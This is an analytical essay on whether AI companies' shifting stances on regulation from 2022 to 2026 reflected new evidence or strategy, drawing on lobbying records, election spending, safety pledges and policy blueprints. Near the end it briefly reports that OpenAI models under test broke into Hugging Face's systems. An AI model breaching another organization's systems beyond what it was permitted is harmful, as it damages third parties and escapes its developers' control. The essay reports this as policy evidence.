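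Meta's release of open models helps explain its criticism of SB 1047, since the bill would have been harder on it than on companies with closed models. But Google also criticized the bill, and it kept its most capable models closed, so openness can't be the only reason. Google has far more products and customers to protect than Anthropic does, and may dislike uncertainty more.

Elon Musk was the other company leader to disagree with his peers. He supported SB 1047 even though it would have applied to his own company, xAI. In March 2023 he had signed the letter calling for a pause, so his support was consistent with his earlier position. He might also have benefited if the state slowed down OpenAI, since xAI was behind.

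The employees' statements are perhaps more informative than their employers'. On September 9, 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Some of them had seen internal test results, and they were freer than a policy department to say what they thought. Their support makes it less likely that OpenAI or Google had private evidence that the danger was small. But the signatories were a tiny, self-selected share of the workforce, and some had already left over disagreements about safety.

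Honest disagreement can explain much of this. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, some experts looking at the same evidence expect large-scale harm to be decades away, while others think it could come within months. Two companies can therefore sincerely want different laws after reading the same results. Honest disagreement explains less well why one company would want different laws at different times as the evidence of danger grows.

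### Two studies of what companies wrote

Researchers have also tried to measure the change by counting. In the first of two relevant studies, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. The texts were by seven executives and investors, with two from each: Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

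He labeled sentences with codes, such as a promise of a utopian future or the acknowledgment of a risk. Each code has a weight of one or two. He divided the counts by the text's length, added up the technology-first points and subtracted the points against that view. A 2,000-word text with six sentences calling technology the driver of progress (weight two) and four putting efficiency first (weight one) would score eight points per thousand words.

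Five of the seven authors moved toward technology-first views between their two texts, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai wrote a balanced article in 2020 about why AI needed regulation, then a strongly technology-first post in 2025 about the Paris summit. Suleyman was the only one to move the other way after ChatGPT's release.

Pérez-Urbina warns that differences between two texts by the same author don't necessarily mean the author's convictions have fundamentally changed, because the texts also differ in purpose, audience and occasion. The warning is especially important for his study because, when he had a choice, he preferred two different types of text per author, such as an op-ed and a blog post. Amodei's two texts are his remarks at Bletchley on Anthropic's safety policy and an essay about the good AI could do. One would expect the essay to be more hopeful even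 if Amodei hadn't changed his mind about anything.

The scores also don't measure fear of catastrophe or support for rules. A text loses one point on technology-first thinking for acknowledging a risk but gains two for proposing a technical solution. An executive who warned that AI might escape human control and then proposed research on controlling it would therefore score as slightly technology-first. In 13 of the 14 texts, including the earliest, the author followed an acknowledged risk with a solution of this kind, so the habit predates the shift this comparison is meant to explain.

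Altman's reversal is the hardest to date because both of his texts come from July to September 2024. The study excluded spoken testimony, so it has nothing from him in 2023 or 2025. His score rose from moderately to extremely technology-first within two months. This is probably because a newspaper op-ed on geopolitics and a personal essay on prosperity call for different tones, rather than because his view of technology changed that much over one summer.

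The paper also counts 18 of the 19 AI leaders in its wider group as having diverged from the safety discourse in 2023, because they didn't sign the letter calling for a pause. But at least five of the 18, including Altman and Amodei, signed the extinction statement two months later, so they accepted the warning even though they rejected a pause as the remedy.

The second study covers only OpenAI. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) asked whether the company talked about ethics or safety. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 of its publications, from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words under 75 concepts, counted them by year and read a subset closely. They found that OpenAI talked overwhelmingly about safety, with only 16 of the web articles using any form of the word "ethics".

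For this purpose the yearly counts are more interesting:

| Word group in OpenAI's web articles | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |

Wilfley and colleagues describe a fivefold spike in safety vocabulary in 2023 and 2024. Their table shows a larger rise, to six times the 2022 count in 2023 and nearly eleven times in 2024. At the pace of its first seven months, the 2025 count would have reached about 550, lower than in 2024 but higher than in 2023.

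OpenAI used the word "safety" most in the year it opposed SB 1047, so it did not simply stop talking about safety once regulation came near. This fits the accounts in which OpenAI kept acknowledging the danger but changed its mind, or its message, about the rules. The fall in its use of "governance" also fits those accounts, although the numbers are small and the word can refer to OpenAI's own board, which fired and rehired Altman in November 2023.

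These are raw counts, so they rise when the company publishes more, and OpenAI grew a lot in these years. They also include both claims that a product is safe and warnings that it isn't. A steadier measure is the number of news articles that OpenAI tagged "Safety", which went from 2 in 2022 to 13 in 2023, then 10 in 2024 and 11 by the middle of 2025. Those numbers are also approximate, because OpenAI has changed its tags on old articles.

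*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that broad promises about what AI might eventually do were already central to industry testimony at the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses made up ten of the sixteen participants. While frontier firms were starting to talk more about opportunity, ordinary companies were mentioning AI risk more often. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) examined a large set of company annual reports and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 9.8 percent in 2023 to 30.4 percent in 2024 and 41.2 percent in 2025. These mentions were not necessarily about catastrophe, and annual reports lag behind events.

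### Weighing the dates

Evidence like this rarely proves an explanation, but it can make one more likely than another. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says by how much:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. If the ratio is one, the evidence doesn't favor either explanation, however dramatic it is.

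Suppose someone initially thinks that strategic repositioning and changed beliefs are equally likely explanations of OpenAI's conduct, so the odds are 1 to 1. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if strategic | Probability if beliefs changed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047 in August 2024 without requesting an equivalent federal law | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
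| OpenAI asks for relief from state laws in March 2025, if there had been no change of government | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| OpenAI makes the same request after Trump's election | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

The first piece of evidence moves the odds to 2 to 1 in favor of strategy, a probability of 67 percent. If the same person then ignored the election and used the ratio of 3 for the March request, the odds would reach 6 to 1, or 86 percent. With the ratio of 1.2, which accounts for the election, they would reach only 2.4 to 1, or 71 percent.

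The election makes the request less useful for distinguishing the two explanations, because it made the request likely under both. A strategic company would have told the new White House what it wanted to hear. A company that had sincerely come to doubt regulation would also have spoken up, because the White House had just asked which rules to remove.

The same mistake grows as more companies are counted. Google also asked for preemption that March. Treating its request as a second, independent clue with a ratio of 3 would give odds of 18 to 1. A ratio of 1.2 for each company gives odds of about 2.9 to 1, and even that is too high if the two companies were answering the same invitation for the same reasons.

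Careful readers of the same dates can still disagree, because the answer also depends on how likely they thought strategy was before seeing the evidence. Someone who gave it only a 20 percent chance would move to about 38 percent on the OpenAI evidence.

The method also shows where dates can help test explanations based on changed beliefs. For example, Altman rejected prior approval weeks after OpenAI warned about biological weapons. Suppose the chance of that sequence is 0.1 if OpenAI had become less afraid of AI, 0.4 if it still feared AI but had lost faith in licensing, and 0.4 if it was repositioning itself. The sequence would then favor either of the last two explanations over the first by four to one. The ratio between the last two would be one, so neither this sequence nor more public statements of the same kind would help distinguish them.

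## Whether private conduct matched the public words

Public statements alone can't show whether Altman lost faith in licensing or was repositioning OpenAI. Private documents and spending are usually better evidence. A company writes to an official in private to get a result, not to impress the public, and the money or computing power it uses for one thing can't go to another.

The most useful acts for judging what someone believes are costly signals, such as buying insurance. Suppose a homeowner pays $2,000 a year to insure against a flood that would do $100,000 of damage. Leaving aside peace of mind, the policy is worth buying only if she thinks the yearly chance of a flood is above 2 percent, so buying it reveals more about her beliefs than anything she says about the river. But if her bank requires the insurance, buying it reveals almost nothing about them. AI companies can likewise act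 because of customers, courts, regulators or earlier promises rather than their beliefs about risk.

### What OpenAI asked of the EU in 2022

Some of the best evidence of private conduct comes from European Commission records that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a first meeting in Brussels in June 2022, at which three OpenAI employees worried that the AI Act would classify general-purpose systems as "high-risk", making them subject to strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not explain what good regulation would look like.

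OpenAI was more specific in September, when it sent EU officials a seven-page white paper. It argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It also wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment. Three of its other requests correspond to changes in the version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023:

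| What OpenAI wanted in 2022 | What Parliament adopted in June 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| No high-risk label for general-purpose systems as such | No wording that made these systems inherently high-risk; a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", meaning powerful models trained on large amounts of data |
| No high-risk label for systems whose text or images could pass for human work | No such label |
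| Exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems that have no material effect on human decisions |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI did get these three requests, but Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so OpenAI's white paper may not have been the reason. Parliament's text was also a negotiating position, and the final law put more duties on the most capable models.

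OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the Act had changed substantially since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The white paper came two months before ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, so OpenAI was already resisting strict rules on its existing products before its best-known call for regulation. The common account, in which the company wanted regulation in 2023 and later turned against it, is wrong about its starting position.

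The requests are consistent with what Altman told the senators, that governments should license future systems and leave current ones mostly alone. But Perrigo doesn't report OpenAI asking the EU for stricter rules on future systems, even though the company had finished training the much more capable GPT-4 a month before it sent the white paper. EU lawmakers were already writing a binding AI law that might have included such rules. The apparent lack of a request is moderate evidence that OpenAI wasn't serious when it later called for licensing. OpenAI could reasonably answer that officials had asked about GPT-3, and that a law organized around uses was a poor place for licensing.

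The Commission's records also contain an early version of Altman's 2025 argument for iterative deployment. At a meeting on March 31, 2023, an OpenAI employee told officials that "learning by operating" was very important.

### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report what they spend. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars. Most of the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums* (Minkin) and *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, two analyses by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The 2023 figures for the three largest companies are calculated from the percentage changes Minkin reports. OpenAI's figures for 2023 and 2024 and Anthropic's for 2023 come from Tech Edition (2025). Anthropic's later totals are sums of the quarterly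 filings copied by Legilist, a lobbying database.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | about 19.2 | 24.4 | 26.3 |
| Alphabet (Google) | about 14.5 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| Microsoft | about 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.13 |

Small changes in the table don't mean much. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) gives lower totals for Google and Microsoft, and reports that Microsoft spent slightly more in 2024 than in 2023.

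OpenAI's spending on lobbying grew more than elevenfold in two years, partly because it hired its first federal lobbyists only in November 2023. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) contrasts this lobbying with the earlier period when Altman came to Washington to support broad regulation. The growth in spending alone doesn't show that OpenAI was paying to stop rules it had once requested, because companies lobby for rules as well as against them. Anthropic's spending also grew about elevenfold, and in 2025 it spent slightly more than OpenAI while endorsing SB 53 and opposing a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

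Lobbyists have to list their subjects on official forms but not which side they took, so the forms don't settle whether companies' private conduct matched their public words. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending on subjects such as artificial intelligence, copyright and cybersecurity, and names no bill. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter is more specific, listing two bills, the government's rules on chip exports, and AI safety and governance.

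The totals for Google, Meta and Microsoft are even harder to interpret, because those companies also lobby on privacy, children's safety and many other subjects. None of these figures includes lobbying in Sacramento on state bills such as SB 1047 and SB 53.

The number of federal lobbyists working on AI grew from 2,210 in 2023 to 3,570 in 2025, when they made up more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Many probably worked for industries other than technology. Nadeam Elshami, who co-leads government relations at a large lobbying firm, told Bloomberg Government that technology clients were not the only ones driving the increase (*Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, 2026).

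### Election money

Election spending is easier to interpret, because political groups usually announce what they want. The largest AI groups of 2025 were super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a network with $100 million behind it, launched that August. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

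Leading the Future promised to support candidates of both parties who wanted a national framework for AI. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, called that phrase an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their AI laws. One of the network's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had written the state's frontier AI law. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that an offshoot, Build American AI, planned an advertising campaign in favor of federal rather than state regulation.

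The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Federal filings account for about $51 million of this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check the rest, since nonprofit groups such as Build American AI don't have to name their donors. Four individuals gave $50 million of the $50.3 million that the main super PAC reported.

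| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount | Recipient's aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 | National framework in place of state AI laws |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 | National framework in place of state AI laws |
| Meta | Company | Two super PACs launched in autumn 2025 | $65 million by February 2026 | Tech-friendly candidates in state elections |
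| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $20 million in early 2026 | AI safety |

Meta put its own money into super PACs to counter what it saw as a flood of overly burdensome state AI bills, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). The spending is strong evidence that Meta opposed such laws, but it doesn't show that Meta changed its mind, because the company had never asked for licensing.

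Anthropic's gift, reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), is the clearest case of a company paying to support regulation. It was more than six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. A company could make such a gift because it thinks AI is dangerous, or because it expects safety rules to hurt its rivals more than itself.

Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority to inspect superintelligence projects. Two years later, he and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network opposing state AI laws. He could support both, since the 2023 proposal excluded weaker models and Leading the Future says it wants national rules. But as far as the public record shows, he did not put comparable money behind a licensing agency or an international inspector, and he had a large financial stake in OpenAI.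 His gift is fairly good evidence of which policies he was willing to fund.

It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, which said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. According to Gizmodo, Altman's own political gifts in 2025 were much smaller, and the largest was $7,000 to a fund supporting Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat.

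Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes the separation between OpenAI and the super PAC. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told the publication that OpenAI was one of his project's four funders and that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had given any money, though OpenAI confirmed that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had advised the super PAC when it was starting up. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, and the evidence does not show that the company itself paid for the network.

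### Safeguards against biological weapons

In May 2025, two weeks after Altman called prior approval disastrous, Anthropic put its "AI Safety Level 3" protections into effect for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Separate programs called classifiers checked the model's conversations as they happened and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also made the model's weights harder to steal, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

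These protections cost money. That January, Anthropic's researchers had reported that an earlier version of the classifiers added about 24 percent to the computing power needed to run a model and made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often. The version Anthropic deployed may have been cheaper to run.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could carry out tasks on the web, as having "high" biological capability on the company's own risk scale. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but added monitoring and other safeguards as a precaution. That month Altman also delayed the company's planned open model for more safety tests. Before the model's release in August, OpenAI researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it, and concluded that even this version fell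 short of the "high" level.

A company that had stopped worrying about catastrophic misuse would have had less reason to adopt these safeguards. There were other pressures, including the promises both companies had made in Seoul and the EU duties due to begin in August. A terrorist attack planned with ChatGPT would also be a commercial disaster for OpenAI, but a company that pays to avoid such a disaster must think it is possible. The safeguards are therefore moderately strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI opposed prior approval because it no longer feared catastrophic misuse.

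Nor do they contradict its opposition. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 20 and reduces its expected losses from a disaster by 50. The company buys it. A legislature then proposes to require the same safeguard of every developer, with audits and delays that would cost this company another 30. The company already has the protection for its own models, so all it gains from the law is safer rivals, which might be worth 10 to it. It opposes the law despite fearing the danger enough to pay for protection. (All of these numbers are invented.)

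The public may judge the law differently. If safer rivals are worth 100 to everyone else, the law is worth having even though it would hurt the company.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI also seems to have scaled back its safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some o3 testers had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, including by automating parts of it.

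Automation can save a lot of time on tests that researchers already know how to run. Those two months had been useful for finding dangers that nobody had thought to test for, and automation helps less with that.

The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework so it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to disclose any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. A sincere fear that restraint is pointless if rivals don't share it could explain the new clause, but so could a wish not to lose customers. Either motive could also explain the shorter testing, so neither decision does much to show whether OpenAI changed its beliefs or repositioned itself strategically. Both decisions do make it harder to believe that safety was the company's overriding concern.

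### The promise of computing power

What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team is more revealing, because the company had promised the team a specific amount of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of what it had "secured to date", to be used over the next four years.

The promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not what it would have later. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the team would be entitled to only 2 percent of the new total. Even so, computing power is expensive enough that keeping the promise would have been a costly signal. One percent of a $1 billion computing budget, for example, is $10 million, more than three times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

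In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team's work over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share, and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after the pledge, and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. The shortfall doesn't account for the computing power used in OpenAI's other safety work.

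OpenAI began falling short of its research promise in 2023 and early 2024, when its public warnings were strongest. So well before Trump's election or the release of DeepSeek's R1, the company was less willing to commit resources to safety than its statements implied. I think this is the best evidence from the period that some of the 2023 message was empty talk, though it concerns the research promise rather than the call for licensing.

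### Emails and subpoenas

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024, and the case made some of its leaders' old emails public. On May 25, 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first.

A month later, Altman told Musk that safety should be a "first-class requirement" for their new lab. He also mentioned a letter about regulation. He thought it best to wait until the lab was running, then release the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety.

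In private, Altman expressed the same worry as in his blog post that February, which makes it more likely that he meant it. The plan for the letter also shows him considering how to time a call for regulation around the launch of his own organization, though he could have done that and still been sincere. But the emails are weaker evidence of his sincerity because Musk was already well known for fearing AI and Altman wanted his support. Gary Marcus, who thinks Altman tells people what they want to hear, could cite the same emails as support for his view.

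Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had less to gain when they emailed Musk in September 2017 to object to how much control he wanted. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and warned that the proposed structure could let him become a dictator. They were risking their main funder's support, which makes their concern about concentrated power more believable. All of these emails are too old to show what anyone at OpenAI believed in 2025.

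In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small nonprofit that had supported SB 53, disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him in the same litigation for material including his private communications about the bill. OpenAI had said little against SB 53 in public. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. That could explain questions about Musk, but it explains less well why OpenAI requested messages about a state safety bill. The request is some evidence that OpenAI disliked the bill more than its public statements suggested. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode did not look great.

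### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also have to describe the main risks to their business in an annual filing called a 10-K. A misleading filing can bring fines, lawsuits or criminal charges, so companies might be more candid there than in a speech.

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings, covering 2020 to 2024. The share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 to 43 percent. To see what kinds of risk the companies meant, two of the researchers labeled 444 sentences from 50 companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. They gave a sentence more than one label when more than one applied.

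| Average number of sentences per filing | Legal risks | Competitive risks | Reputational risks | Risks to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| All 50 companies | 11 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The 50 companies wrote most about new laws, lawsuits and falling behind competitors. When the largest technology companies mentioned harm to society, they often attributed it to other people's misuse of AI. None of the 50 disclosed a risk from dangerous capabilities in AI itself.

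Companies' annual filings (10-Ks) don't show that executives who warned of extinction in public told investors something else. The law requires companies to disclose risks to the company and its shares, not to humanity, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the filings are a limited guide to where companies stand on AI risk. Google, for example, left dangerous capabilities in its models out of its annual filing, but it had published a framework for handling them in May 2024, so the omission doesn't mean that nobody at the company took them seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders had given some of the strongest warnings, were privately owned throughout these years and filed no 10-Ks.

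*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a broader search, which covered annual reports, websites and AI policies from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks that companies in the whole sample acknowledged most often, so the companies were mostly omitting loss of control, not misuse. This study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because it covers only listed companies.

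### How far each kind of evidence goes

OpenAI's private conduct is stronger evidence against some of the simpler explanations for why it changed what it said than it is for any one explanation. There is less evidence about the other companies, except on what Meta and Anthropic chose to fund.

| Evidence | What it favors | How strongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2022 requests to the EU | A steady dislike of strict rules on current products, and not a simple reversal after 2023 | Strongly |
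| The same requests, with no known proposal for licensing | Cheap talk in 2023 over a firm wish for licensing | Moderately |
| Lobbying totals | None of the explanations | Hardly at all |
| The Brockmans' gifts | Opposition to state AI laws by Brockman himself | Strongly for him, weakly for OpenAI |
| Meta's super PACs | Steady opposition to state AI laws | Strongly |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | Real support for safety rules, from fear or commercial interest | Strongly for the support, weakly for either motive |
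| Safeguards of 2025 | Continued fear of catastrophic misuse | Moderately |
| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Pressure from rivals, whether sincere or commercial | Moderately |
| Unkept promise of computing power | Cheap talk about safety research in 2023 | Moderately |
| Altman's emails of 2015 | Early private worry, against staged warnings | Moderately |
| Annual filings | None of the explanations | Hardly at all |

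## Whether the 2026 calls for binding rules followed new evidence or new incentives

In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all called for government-backed controls on frontier models. If companies' views follow evidence, they should support binding rules again when AI becomes visibly more dangerous, even if the rules are expensive. If their public positions follow incentives, support should return when rules become cheaper for them or when opposing rules becomes embarrassing. Changes in leadership explain little this time, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis still ran the same organizations and Trump was still president.

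Unfortunately for this test, the danger and the incentives grew in the same months.

### The plans of June and July

Fortune (2026) reported that in April critics were still calling OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". On June 3 the company published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), which asked Congress for a federal law. Khan (2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

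The blueprint would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. Once it had the staff and expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would test each model and recommend safeguards, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If the center missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

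Khan points out that this rule would have the least force when the center was busiest. She thinks disclosure and liability after the fact can work for most of what the blueprint covers, but neither can undo a catastrophe.

The blueprint still went further than OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, which offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws. In 2026 OpenAI wanted the same relief from state laws on frontier risks, but offered to accept mandatory evaluations, yearly audits and incident reporting in return.

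A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet safety standards. Outside evaluators would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

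Amodei also explained why he hadn't called for binding rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a law written in advance might have required a lot of useless work and missed the real risks. He cited his two letters on SB 1047 as attempts to deal with this problem. He thought the evidence had become undeniable in the previous few months. His main example was Anthropic's own Mythos model, which had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

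Amodei's explanation looks like a sincere revision because he gave a reason and a rough date, and Anthropic had made the same argument about unsettled science in 2024. But it leaves out his Senate testimony of July 2023, when he wanted new models to be required to pass safety tests before release. He also gave a second reason for his earlier restraint. He wrote that transparency laws and export controls were not enough, but had "felt like all that was possible". So by his own account, Anthropic had been asking for less than it thought necessary because it didn't expect to get more.

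The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more tentative about blocking releases. Axios described Amodei's plan as giving a federal agency the power to block releases from the first day. In the framework, Anthropic instead gives lawmakers a range of options and says they could begin with a lighter version. Under one option, the agency would have to sue. Under another, it could act only on listed violations, such as an outside evaluator finding a significant risk of catastrophe.

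Altman and other executives discussed a standards forum with heads of government at the G7 summit on June 17, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Two weeks later, in the Financial Times, he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and make AI technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended adding governments and civil society to the companies' standards process and making the results enforceable.

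On July 14, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body to test AI models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of the new body's funding and, at first, would voluntarily show it their models up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis wanted it in operation by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

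Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, Fortune (2026) reported, and Altman and Elon Musk praised it. Praising it committed them to little, because no legislature was voting on it and its first stage was voluntary.

### OpenAI between July and September

The best comparison of the year is between two posts that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on July 15 and September 9.

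In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois but warned other states not to add much to them. He feared "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws, as OpenAI had in an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom. He also thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Under his strategy, which he called "reverse federalism", states would pass matching laws that Congress could later turn into a national standard.

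Later that month, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in even though California's SB 53 didn't require it to. On August 21 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The changes would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, and to protect their own systems better throughout development. OpenAI hadn't supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, and The Next Web calls it the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

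In September, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Until Congress acted, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He endorsed four more California bills and said OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the "recent jump in capabilities". He also wanted governments to agree on when AI development should slow down or stop.

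In eight weeks, OpenAI went from warning states against doing too much to urging them to do more. Most of the incentives critics point to, including the state laws, the coming elections and the hope of preemption, already existed on July 15. The main change was in the evidence. The new evidence included the break-in and OpenAI's finding in August that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

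But the break-in also embarrassed OpenAI. A company whose models have just hacked another business needs to look responsible, whatever it believes. In the model of when a company endorses a rule, the break-in therefore raised both B, the expected benefit of a rule, and R, the gain in reputation from endorsing it.

The four bills were also fairly cheap for OpenAI to support:

| California bill | What it would do | Who would bear most of the duties |
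| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 813 | Set up a way to designate independent organizations that assess AI risks | The assessors |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register, be independent and be transparent | The auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies |
| AB 1864 | Make sellers of synthetic DNA and the machines that produce it follow federal screening standards | Those sellers |

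Of the four bills, SB 1119 was the most likely to put substantial duties on OpenAI, and Lehane wrote that it built on measures the company had already advanced through its products. All four had passed the Legislature, so OpenAI's support could affect only the governor's decision. That support could still matter, because the governor can veto a bill the Legislature has passed, as happened with SB 1047.

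The August request would have bound OpenAI more directly, and the company accompanied it with expensive steps of its own. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

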